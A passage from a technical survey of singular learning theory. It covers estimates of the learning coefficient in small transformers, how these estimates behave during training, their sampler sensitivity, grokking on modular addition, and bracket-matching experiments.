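Gibson and colleagues directly tested whether the speed of learning affects which solution networks learn. In their Markov task, networks went straight to memorising when K was below about 94, and learned the general solution first when K was above it. The researchers then slowed the learning of the general circuit by rescaling the gradient of one of its components, which roughly doubled the value of K at the boundary. Rescaling the gradient doesn't change the network's outputs at any parameter setting, so the boundary moved even though every solution kept the same loss, λ and free energy. Near K = 94, networks that differed only in their random seed split between those that formed the general circuit early and those that had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

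So in that task a posterior cannot explain where the lower boundary falls. Carroll and colleagues attribute the corresponding boundary in regression to the discrete solution's λ overtaking that of ridge. Their measurements fit this explanation, but a race could produce the same boundary, because a network takes longer to memorise more tasks. Rescaling gradients in the regression transformer would show which explanation is right. The race account is weaker on the later switch, because it too relies on the memorising solution's lower loss to explain why the network eventually abandons the general one.

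Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning also faded in a classification task, even though it was sufficient to solve every training example. The training loss was still falling as the ability faded, which suggests that the old and new solutions were not tied in accuracy, a case the crossover prediction would not cover. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the network came to combine stored associations with the labels present in the context, rather than relying on memorisation alone. The old and new strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

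Transformers can also learn in the opposite order. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) describes networks trained to predict sine curves that first store the functions in their weights and only later rely on the examples in the context. This is consistent with the loss–complexity account if the stored solution is simpler, and with the race account if it is quicker to learn. Distinguishing the two accounts would require measuring both λ and learning speed in a task where the simpler solution is slower to learn.

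## A small language model whose training divides into stages

In the regression experiments, the researchers knew both solutions in advance and could write each as a formula. Nobody has a list of such solutions for ordinary text. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore began by estimating λ throughout the training of a small language model. They used the estimates to divide training into stages, then looked for what the network had learned in each stage.

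### Finding the stages

The network is a transformer with 3,355,016 parameters, and its only layers are two attention layers with eight heads each. At every position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies in information mainly from those with the highest weights. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 5,000. Training took 50,000 steps and made a single pass through about 5 billion tokens.

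Hoogland and colleagues ran the SGLD estimator on checkpoints saved during training, with 20 chains of 200 steps at each one. They smoothed the resulting curve, calculated its slope against log training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. This method draws on the idea of Bayesian transitions. A plateau in λ may mark a moment when the network stays near one solution before moving towards another. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic time scale and the threshold for "nearly zero". Once the researchers had chosen these, a program could find the boundaries without further judgement.

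| Training steps | Estimated λ | Main change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Rises | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Falls | Starts to form the induction circuit |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Rises | Completes the induction circuit |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | Roughly level | None found |

In the first stage, the network learns bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. Its loss comes within 0.3 nats (units based on natural logarithms) of the lowest that bigram frequencies allow. It doesn't use word order beyond the current token. Before step 900, deleting the parameters that encode each token's position hardly changed the loss.

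After that, position matters, and the network memorises specific longer sequences that occur often, called n-grams. For example, the small vocabulary splits "Supreme" into "S", "up" and "reme", so the network needs to remember a three-token sequence to complete the word.

An induction circuit, by contrast, can complete a sequence that never appeared in training if it appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a novel introduces a family called Dursley, which the vocabulary splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the network first processes "urs", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "D" and records at the position of "urs" that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses this record to attend to the position of "urs" and makes "urs" the likely next token. The same procedure works for any name, so the solution is general, but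 it is limited to sequences that repeat within a text.

Hoogland and colleagues tested for the two kinds of head on sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. Attention to the previous token rose between steps 6,500 and 17,000 in two first-layer heads. Two second-layer heads began to find earlier matches after step 8,500. In the same period, the network's predictions of the 500th token of a text improved relative to those of the 50th, as expected if it was using the earlier text. The heads had begun to use each other's outputs during the n-gram stage, before any of these measures changed.

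### A solution that gets simpler and less robust

The researchers repeated the analysis on a transformer with 51,717 parameters that learns in-context regression. Each task has four unknown numbers and eight examples, and every training sequence uses a new task. In the first 1,000 steps, the network learns to always predict zero, which is the best guess that ignores the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learns to use the examples. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, λ falls in two stages while the loss on typical sequences continues to improve.

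During part of the period in which λ falls, the network gets worse at regression on unusually large inputs, those with more than about three times the normal variance. Neither λ nor the training loss gives much information about these inputs, because they are so rare in training. Based on the known distribution of the squared inputs in a sequence, only about three of the 128 million training sequences would have squared inputs that sum to at least three times the average. The network can therefore simplify its solution and do worse on such sequences with almost no increase in training loss.

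The simplification probably comes from a collapse of weights in the layer normalisation modules, which rescale the network's internal signals with one weight per dimension. Most of the 64 weights in the last of these modules shrink towards zero, so the network computes its prediction from a handful of dimensions. If a weight and its accompanying bias are exactly zero, the parameters that act on that dimension no longer affect the output or contribute to λ. The collapse occurred even though the researchers did not penalise large weights. They conjecture that it explains part of the fall in λ, but could not say how much, because the trained weights are small rather than exactly zero.

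### What the coincidence in time can establish

The evidence linking λ to these changes is that they happen at about the same time. Hoogland and colleagues did not alter the geometry to see whether the circuit still formed, or block the circuit to see what happened to λ, and they leave a causal test to future work. The 2025 journal version of the paper replaces "drives" with "and" in its title, which fits the evidence better. The researchers also searched for changes after they had found the stage boundaries, and a long enough search would find some change in almost any interval. This doubt applies less to the induction circuit, because other researchers had already described it and how to measure it.

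Five training runs of the language model from different starting points all showed its first four stages, and five runs of the regression model showed all of its stages. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained three more language models in the same way. Every run produced at least one induction head, even though λ for the whole network never fell in some of them, so the circuit can apparently form without a fall in total λ.

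The rises in λ are consistent with the crossover prediction, because the loss fell as λ rose. As with the toy autoencoder, this is a weak test, since most accounts of learning would predict growing complexity. The falls are harder to explain. A solution with a lower λ than another and no higher loss has lower free energy at every large n, so a Bayesian learner would have favoured it all along rather than switching to it at some sample size. Hoogland and colleagues make the same point and call the falls an open problem. They add that the falls are not explained by theories of deep linear networks either, in which solutions become steadily more complex. Noise that moves a network along a valley towards lower λ could produce such a fall, but nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

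### λ for a single attention head

Wang and colleagues measured λ for separate parts of the language model. For one attention head, they froze all the other weights and let the sampler vary only that head's weights. The result measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks within that head's parameter space. They could also calculate the loss on different text to see which kind of data a head's weights matter for.

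They classified the 16 heads separately, mostly by replacing each head's output with its average and examining the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two performed induction. The other eleven mostly stored n-grams, though three specialised in matching brackets, quotation marks or paired expressions such as "neither" and "nor".

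The curves of λ over training fell into groups that matched these types. In the second layer, the induction and bracket heads ended with low λ. The heads that stored n-grams ended with higher λ, and the more n-grams a head stored, the higher its λ. This supports the idea that a low learning coefficient indicates a general algorithm. But the sample is small, with only eight heads per layer, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The grouping also held in the three additional training runs, with a few misclassified heads.

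When λ was measured on computer code instead, it rose for the induction heads and fell for the n-gram heads in the second layer, so that the induction heads had the higher values. Code is full of repeated names and phrases, which makes induction more useful and English n-grams less useful. The weights, and therefore the algorithms, were the same in both measurements, so a head's λ partly reflects how much the loss on a given kind of text depends on that head. A low value may mean that the head is simple or only that it is not much needed for that text.

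At the end of training, other measures ranked the heads in nearly the same order as λ did, including the total curvature of the loss with respect to a head's weights and the rise in loss after swapping the head's output for its output on a different text. During training, curvature was noisier than λ and did not separate the second stage from the third.

The measurements on single heads may also explain why λ fell after step 6,500. Around that time, λ for simple n-grams began to fall in the first-layer heads that stored them. At step 8,500, for example, one of these heads predicted "ago" after phrases such as "one year". By the end of training, a head in the second layer did this instead. Meanwhile, some first-layer heads had begun to supply information that a bracket-matching head in the second layer needed for nested brackets. So the network may have been discarding duplicates of simple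 facts as its layers began to work together.

### Estimates made on a slope

All of these conclusions depend on estimates that go beyond the theory, which defines λ only at a local minimum of the population loss. A network in the middle of training is usually not at such a minimum, and the checks against known values do not cover this case. Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, and showed that in small ReLU networks SGLD agrees almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. In both tests they centred the sampler on the parameters that had generated the data, which are a true minimum.

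A simple case from Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows what can go wrong elsewhere. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature. The gradient pulls the samples downhill, and the localisation spring of strength γ pulls them back. They settle around a point at distance nβ|g|/γ from the checkpoint, where the loss is lower by nβ|g|²/γ. The estimator multiplies the average change in loss by nβ, which gives

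λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|² / γ.

With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a gradient of length 1 would by itself produce an impossible estimate of −4.5. In a real network, curvature also makes a positive contribution, which partly cancels the gradient's negative one. A fall in the estimate during training could therefore mean that the solution has become simpler or that the gradient has grown. Stronger localisation reduces the gradient's contribution, and Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates when the localisation is strong enough. They call the estimator's apparent success away from minima an open theoretical problem.

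Another method estimates λ from the variance of the samples' loss, so it doesn't require subtracting the loss at the checkpoint. If the excess loss of the samples follows the gamma distribution described earlier, its variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² gives λ. Imai proved in 2019 that this works under the theory's usual assumptions. But researchers normally calculate the loss on small batches of data, and random differences between batches add to the variance. In June 2026, Cai published a correction that evaluates each sampled setting on several fresh batches, uses the spread among the results to measure the batch noise, and subtracts that noise from the variance.

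Cai tried this on five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. After 40 passes through the data, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected curve fell between passes 40 and 100 in all five runs, while the corrected curve reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. Across four localisation strengths, 19 of the 20 corrected curves dropped early and rose late.

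The correction does not solve the problem of slopes or remove errors in the sampling itself. On the plain slope above, the variance method gives (nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is wrong by the same amount in the other direction. The correction also matters little for the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found, because they used the average loss, in which batch noise tends to cancel.

### Sensitivity to the sampler

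*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes a test in which researchers varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model. They found a log-linear relationship between the localisation strength and the estimate of λ at several step sizes, with no range of localisation strengths over which the estimate stayed constant.

The stage boundaries can move too. When Wang and colleagues raised nβ from 23 to 30 and measured λ on other kinds of text, the fall in λ between steps 6,500 and 8,500 shifted to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on some texts and flattened out on others. They believe the higher nβ, rather than the texts, caused most of this. They also say they can't guarantee that any λ value for a transformer is accurate, though they have reason to trust the order in which λ ranks the heads.

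*From Global to Local* (2025) compares ordinary SGLD with a version that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, using both to estimate λ for single attention heads at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The adjusted version gave more consistent curves. When the step size was too large, it failed with numerical errors, whereas ordinary SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning.

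Watanabe's rule for setting the temperature would give an nβ of about 324,000 for the 5 million sequences in the language model's training data. Hoogland and colleagues found that this made sampling impractical, so they based nβ on the batch size of 100 instead, which gives about 22. At that temperature, an estimate of 22 means that the sampled networks' loss is on average 1 nat per token higher than the trained network's, which is a large drop in performance. The estimates also have a ceiling, as they do for the regression transformers, because an estimate above about 185 would require the samples to do worse than uniform guessing. These estimates therefore describe a broad region around the trained network, and one cannot assume that they equal the λ that governs the posterior at large n.

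### Curvature and λ in a billion-parameter model

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the estimator to much larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Until recently, nobody had compared the estimates for models that large with a mechanism identified by other means.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles made this comparison in November 2026, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model predicts closing brackets in nested strings, at all 154 of its saved checkpoints. The model has 144 components, made up of 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary neurons. The team identified 26 components that carry out the task by removing and restoring components,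 without using any geometric measurements. At the end of training, the model predicts about 60% of closing brackets correctly.

The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the localisation was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull toward the checkpoint and contained no information about the loss. The study therefore kept only samples that left the predictions almost unchanged, and replaced the usual loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and positive wherever the predictions differ, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, even where the usual loss has a slope. The measurement then describes how tightly the weights determine the model's current predictions, rather than how well those predictions fit the data.

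This set-up allowed the team to separate the estimate into a part that comes from ordinary curvature and a remainder. The Fisher information matrix contains the curvature, and its eigenvalues μ_i measure how steeply the loss rises along independent directions. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the estimate would be

q = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i),

where τ plays the role of nβ and r is the typical displacement that the spring allows. A direction with τr²μ_i = 99 contributes 0.495, nearly the full 1/2, and a direction with τr²μ_i = 0.01 contributes only 0.005. At a large τ, the formula approximately counts the directions that the predictions constrain. At a small τ, it is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total curvature. In that range, the estimate measures mainly the kind of flatness that λ is supposed to go beyond.

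At τr² = 10,000, the remainder, which corrects for the non-quadratic shape of the loss, was typically 0.032% of the part due to curvature. The Fisher matrix therefore accounts for nearly all of the estimate in the region where predictions stay the same. But its eigenvalues decline gradually, with no gap between constrained and free directions, so the count does not level off as τr² increases. Between τr² = 10,000 and 1,000,000, it grew roughly as the 0.6 power of τr², or about sixteenfold. Vaintrob's objection implies this dependence on scale.

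A sampler that moves further from the trained weights does detect something besides curvature. After controlling for curvature, changes in the standard sampler's estimates correlated at 0.50 with the non-quadratic part of the loss. That part changed in much the same way in every component, so it did not show which components mattered for the task. The standard estimates also correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, an ability that none of the local measurements tracked. The standard estimates may therefore be useful signs of the whole model's development, even though they do not describe the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights.

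At the final checkpoint, a local estimate of λ ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing it. This correlation barely fell, to 0.50, when the team replaced each component's damage curve with the median curve for all components, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the model.

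The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it barely reflected the growth of the bracket circuit. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. As those 26 became more important, their effect grew mainly along directions that the predictions already constrained, which raises the curvature in those directions but adds almost nothing to the count.

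## Modular addition, where memorising gives way to a general rule

The regression transformers found a general solution early and later dropped it for a memorising one. Networks that learn modular addition do the reverse. They fit their training examples early but do badly on new ones for a long time. Then, without any more training data, they come to answer nearly all the new ones correctly. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022. It looks like a natural test of the tie-break prediction, because the memorising and general solutions both fit the training data.

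### The task and a rule that solves it

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 53, the sum of 50 and 10 is 7. There are p² possible pairs of numbers to add, or 2,809 for p = 53. Experimenters typically train a network on a fixed 40% of them, about 1,120 pairs, and hold back the rest for validation. A network that only memorises the training sums and guesses the rest gets about 1 in 53 of the unseen sums right.

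*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Ben Cullen and three colleagues, March 2026) studies this task in a network simple enough that we can work out λ by counting. The network has K hidden neurons. Each one looks up a number for a and a number for b, adds them, and squares the result. The network's p outputs, one per possible answer, are weighted sums of these squares. The correct answer's output should be 1 and the others 0.

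A network whose neurons square their inputs can implement the general rule. Two such neurons can multiply two numbers, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Suppose the looked-up numbers are sines and cosines of θa and θb, where θ = 2πk/p for some whole number k. Their products combine into cos θ(a + b) and sin θ(a + b), which the output weights turn into cos θ(a + b − c). This is largest when c is the right answer. Each frequency k takes eight neurons. For p = 53 there are 26 distinct frequencies, so 208 neurons are enough for the whole table. Adding all the frequencies with equal weight gives the required outputs exactly, apart from a constant that Cullen and colleagues' loss ignores. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer and found a circuit built from such sines and cosines.

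### Why the large-sample formula does not apply directly

The two solutions have equal loss on the training pairs, but the memorising solution has higher population loss. If an experimenter kept drawing new examples from the whole table, about 60% of them would be pairs that the memorising network had never seen. According to the crossover prediction, the network's losses on those pairs would eventually shift the posterior away from the memorising solution, whatever that solution's learning coefficient.

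An exact tie is possible on this task because the table of sums is finite. A network that stores all 2,809 sums computes the same function as one that applies the rule, so the tie-break prediction applies exactly to these two networks. But in that case there are no unseen sums to generalise to.

Grokking happens while the dataset stays fixed, so Cullen and colleagues study the landscape of the training loss. They use λ to describe how much of the parameter space around a solution has nearly minimal *training* loss. This has a Bayesian reading if we imagine a learner that repeatedly draws examples from the same 1,120 pairs. The memorising and general solutions agree on every pair, so the tie-break prediction applies, and the learner would increasingly favour the solution with the lower λ as it drew more examples. Cullen and colleagues explicitly decline to equate sample size with training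 time. They use λ to ask which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and treat the timing of the switch as a question for experiment.

This approach loses the guarantee about generalisation that Watanabe's theory provides. In that theory, when the model can represent the truth, a Bayesian learner's expected generalisation error is λ/n to leading order, and Cullen and colleagues cite this link between low λ and good generalisation. But the result applies to fresh examples from the distribution that supplied the data. If that distribution consists of the training pairs, a fresh example is another training pair, so the theorem implies nothing about the other 60% of the table. Whether low λ goes with success there has to be measured.

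### Counting directions in the two solutions

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues use a description of early training in which the output weights fit the data quickly while the hidden neurons barely change. They freeze the hidden neurons, which makes the network linear in its output weights. λ is then half the number of independent directions in which the output weights can change the predictions:

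λ = ½ p · min(l, K),

where l is the number of independent patterns that the hidden neurons can produce across the data. They prove that l is at least 2p − 1, and for widths well below p² they give a range from p(2p − 1)/2 to pK/2.

The general solution comes from later training, when the hidden neurons learn too. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves the output unchanged, so one direction has no effect and 3p − 1 remain. If the solution is generic, meaning that no special relations hold among the neurons, then λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for K neurons.

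| Solution | Formula for λ | Value at p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, frozen hidden neurons | p(2p − 1)/2 to pK/2 | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generic, hidden neurons free | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The generic formulas alone therefore don't give the general solution the lower λ. They give it a λ about three times the top of the memorising range. The top is the right figure for comparison because sums of squared neurons can produce any pattern over the pairs, so l is p² = 2,809. This exceeds the width, so the frozen-feature formula gives exactly 27,136, the top of the range.

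Much of the gap arises because the memorising figure counts only the output layer's weights, while the generalising figure counts the weights in both layers. The free energy formula compares regions of one parameter space, so the same weights should be free to vary in both solutions. Once the memorising network's hidden weights can also vary, the generic formula applies to it too, because that formula doesn't depend on whether the solution generalises.

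The figure of 80,896 is also too high for this dataset. The loss is a sum of squared errors, one for each output on each pair. Around an ordinary solution that fits the data exactly, the loss can rise in at most as many directions as there are errors, so λ is at most half the number of errors. That limit is about 74,400 for the full table, which has 2,809 × 53 errors, and about 29,800 for the training pairs. The generic formula exceeds both limits because its derivation assumes that any two different quadratic functions the network can represent give different outputs somewhere in the data. In an appendix, Cullen and colleagues verify a condition of this kind for inputs spread over a sphere. The condition fails for modular addition because a quadratic function of the inputs has 5,671 coefficients per output, and 2,809 pairs are too few to determine them.

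Cullen and colleagues allow for a general solution that uses fewer neurons. They replace K with an effective width, the number of distinct neurons that contribute to the output, provided that those neurons are in a generic arrangement. They describe the formula for the full width as a reference value, not a classification of every solution. For the general solution's λ to fall below 27,136, the effective width would have to be at most about 343, or a third of the neurons. The 208-neuron construction shows that such a solution exists, since a network with only those neurons would have a λ of at most 16,432. But Cullen and colleagues did not measure the effective width of their trained networks, so it is unknown whether it is near 343.

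In a wide network, neurons that don't contribute to the output can still raise λ. Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero removes it from the output, but if its incoming weights are not zero, any change to the outgoing weights raises the loss. Each such neuron can add up to 53/2 to λ. If all 1,024 neurons still produced independent patterns, λ would be at least 27,136, even if few of them contributed to the output. For the general solution to have a lower λ than the memorising one, many neurons must duplicate one another or have their incoming weights go to zero too, which might happen under weight decay, a penalty on large weights that other researchers link to grokking.

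The claim that grokking takes a network from higher to lower λ therefore rests on measurements of trained networks.

### Measurements from 2023

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob made early measurements of the learning coefficient at a hackathon in October 2023, reported in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They used the SGLD estimator on single-layer networks that had learned the rule. The estimate grew almost linearly with p, at about 8p, whereas their theory for a single circuit predicted 4p.

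To compare this with memorising, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same kind of network on a random operation, a table of arbitrary answers with no rule to find. The estimate of λ for these networks grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, it almost matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, storing the examples would add about 500 to λ, compared with about 200 for the rule. The quadratic fit got worse for larger p, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorise so many answers.

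These results support the idea that a memorised table has a higher λ than a general rule, and that the difference grows with p. But the two sets of networks were trained on different data, so the results compare λ across two tasks. The tie-break requires the λ of two solutions that fit the same examples, which these results don't give.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked λ during training. They restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, which reduces the problems with estimating λ at points where the loss still slopes. The estimate then followed the validation loss, even though it used only training data. However, one reader who commented on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* could not tell from the λ curve when the network began to generalise, and thought the falling training loss might explain the curve's early rise.

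### A peak in λ before the network generalises

Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ while training their quadratic networks. They trained their baseline network for 100,000 passes through the data with p = 53, and estimated λ from the training pairs alone. The estimate climbed to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy rose. They found similar curves when they varied p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay.

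This is the pattern we would expect from the tie-break prediction if training favours the solutions that a posterior favours. The network has already fitted its training data when λ falls, so the fall does not reduce training loss much. The small regression transformer showed similar late falls in λ, but it got worse on unusually large inputs, whereas this network gets better on unseen ones.

They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions, estimating it at each checkpoint by averaging the curvature along 100 random vectors. Later in training, the estimate of λ and the trace stop moving together, so the estimate of λ measures something different from total curvature, at least in these networks. Away from a minimum, the trace can be misleading because upward and downward curvature cancel. For example, the function x² − y² has a trace of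 zero even though it is curved.

It is less clear that the estimate measures the λ in the formulas. Cullen and colleagues sampled with nβ = 30, so an estimate of 27,136 would mean that the sampled networks' loss was on average about 900 higher than the trained network's. A network that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 1, so these samples would be far outside the region of nearly equal loss. A smaller estimate would not match the formula. Because their estimates changed by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, they consider exact comparisons with theory difficult and compare only estimates made with identical settings.

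The remaining test of the theory is how λ scales. The general formula predicts that the final λ grows linearly with p at fixed width K, and nearly in proportion to K at fixed p. Both predictions fit the trained networks. But pK/2, the frozen-feature value for memorising, is also linear in p and in K. The slopes of the two formulas differ by a factor of about three, which the estimator can't resolve when its overall scale is unknown. The observed scaling is therefore no evidence that the trained networks have the λ of a general solution rather than a memorising one.

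Cullen and colleagues relate λ to how long a network takes to generalise. They score each run by the gap between its training and validation accuracy, averaged over all of training. A run that memorises at once, gets every validation question wrong for the first 30% of training and then answers everything correctly scores 0.3. A run that never reaches 95% validation accuracy scores zero, so a low score alone doesn't show that a network generalised quickly. Higher learning rates gave lower scores and lower peaks in λ. The researchers suggest that large steps steer training away from sharp, high-λ regions, but stress that this is an interpretation rather than a derived result. A simpler possible explanation is that a higher learning rate moves the weights further at every step, so training would cover the same route in fewer passes, whatever the value of λ along it.

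### One rule, many learning coefficients

The width experiment bears on whether a low learning coefficient marks a general algorithm. Networks of every width that Cullen and colleagues tested learned to generalise, yet the final λ grew with the width. They argue that λ would have stayed the same if a wide network were just a narrow one with redundant neurons, and infer that wider networks spread the solution over more neurons. Another possible explanation is the way λ is estimated. At a high sampling temperature, each additional weight that the sampler disturbs can raise the loss a little, so the estimate may grow with the number of weights even if the solution is no more complex in the theory's sense.

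*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports a weaker dependence on size. Panickssery and Vaintrob's largest network was more than three times the size of their smallest, but its λ was only slightly higher. For p = 53, their networks learned between four and seven copies of the trigonometric circuit, while λ stayed within about 10%. This is hard to reconcile with λ growing in proportion to width because more neurons take part. The two groups used different architectures and sampler settings, and nobody has run both sets of networks under the same conditions.

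*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses multilayer perceptrons and transformers and finds that solutions that look different at the level of single neurons all implement one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. If this is right, differences in λ between networks of different widths do not come from different algorithms. λ varies among networks that share an algorithm, depending on how the weights carry it out and how many weights there are. A low λ can then count in favour of a general solution only over an alternative in the same architecture, and an absolute value of λ does not show whether a network has found the rule.

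*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports a case where the memorising solution had a lower λ than the general one, though only in a footnote and without the data. The task was to fit sine waves, with a wide ReLU network as the memorising solution and a linear regression on sines and cosines as the general one. The ReLU network had the lower λ because so many of its weights were redundant. This does not contradict the tie-break prediction, which compares regions of a single model, but it shows why ranking different models by λ does not rank them by how well they generalise.

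### Does free energy predict when a network groks?

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy determines how long a network takes to reach the general solution, since a Bayesian preference for that solution would not by itself determine the time. Under Arrhenius's law in chemistry, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier the molecules cross. Lakkapragada proposed that the time between memorising and grokking is likewise exponential in the change in free energy, calculated from the training loss and the estimated λ at those two points.

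The main test trained 500 networks with p = 53 on 40% of the pairs, and only 168 of them grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time had a weak negative relationship with the change in free energy, which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the hypothesis. But the paper is inconsistent about the sign of this change. Lakkapragada defines it as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, which would be positive if grokking lowered free energy, and then calls it negative. Under the written definition, the negative relationship means that networks with larger drops in free energy grokked sooner. This fits the idea behind the hypothesis, but the stated equation predicts a positive relationship.

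Leaving out the other 332 networks may also have distorted the relationship. Some of them might have grokked with more training, and those would have been the slowest runs. If their changes in free energy differed from those of the included networks, adding them could have steepened, flattened or even reversed the slope.

A second test used 60 toy autoencoders of the kind in which Chen and colleagues studied jumps between polygons. The slope was upward, but it became downward when Lakkapragada detected the jumps by a cruder method, without smoothing the loss curve. Lakkapragada judged this test inconclusive.

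The hypothesis also replaces the quantity in Arrhenius's law, the height of the barrier above the starting point, with how far the energy drops on the other side. Two memorising networks could have the same drop in energy from grokking and still take very different times to grok if one had a higher barrier to cross. Lakkapragada did not measure any barriers, and lists a method for estimating them as future work.

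*Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which energy barriers do set the waiting time. Weight decay trapped deep linear networks in a low-accuracy state, and they escaped only when the noise in SGD carried them over a barrier. The escape times followed Arrhenius's law. The delays varied over two orders of magnitude and looked like grokking, but the explanation does not involve memorising, generalising or λ. The paper also reports evidence that the same mechanism operates in nonlinear networks.

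A network that groks modular addition may not face a barrier. If a valley of equally low training loss joins the two solutions, noise can move the network along it without raising the training loss, and the waiting time depends on the valley's length and the strength of the drift. One could search for low-loss paths between checkpoints saved before and after grokking, as Di Carlo and colleagues did between separately trained image classifiers, and then estimate λ along any path found.

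## Bracket matching, where two rules fit the same training data

In bracket matching, two different rules correctly classify every string that the training distribution can produce, so more data from that distribution cannot separate them by accuracy. In modular addition, by contrast, a memorising solution and a general one are equally accurate only on the training pairs. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used bracket matching to test whether changing λ would change which rule networks learn.

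### Two rules and the strings that separate them

The network reads an even-length string of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. The Equal-Count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The Nested rule accepts it only if the brackets pair up properly. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) splits proper nesting into two conditions: the totals must be equal, which is the Equal-Count rule, and no initial part of the string may contain more closing than opening brackets.

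Both rules can be applied by hand with a running total that starts at zero, goes up by one for each opening bracket and goes down by one for each closing bracket. Equal-Count accepts if the total ends at zero. Nested also requires that the total never falls below zero.

| String | Running total | Equal-Count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | Rejects | Rejects |
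| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Accepts | Rejects |

The 200,000 distinct training strings include some like the first two but none like the third. Both rules accept the same half of them and reject the rest. Each network trains on the full set five times. The test set is 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. A network's score is the share it rejects, so a network that follows Equal-Count scores 0 and one that follows Nested scores 1.

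This makes the task the cleanest setting for testing the tie-break prediction. Because the two rules give the same answer on every possible training string, the random fluctuations that grow as √n don't affect the comparison between them, and λ can determine which is favored. Which rule the network learned is then visible only on the excluded strings.

In real networks, the tie is only approximate. A network with finite weights always gives the wrong answer some probability, so its loss is never exactly zero. With n = 200,000, log n is 12.2, and a gap of 0.001 in loss matters as much as a difference of 16 in λ. Wang and Murfet treat both losses as zero. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (2026) that trained weights are only approximately at a minimum of the loss.

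### What ordinary training produces

The task comes from *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), who trained 270 transformers on it and released their weights. They found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, consistently favoured Nested, while transformers varied. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the transformers more fully, with 90 networks at each depth.

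| Layers | Parameters | Accept every test string | Reject at least 90% of test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 103,000 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 153,000 | 5 | 13 |

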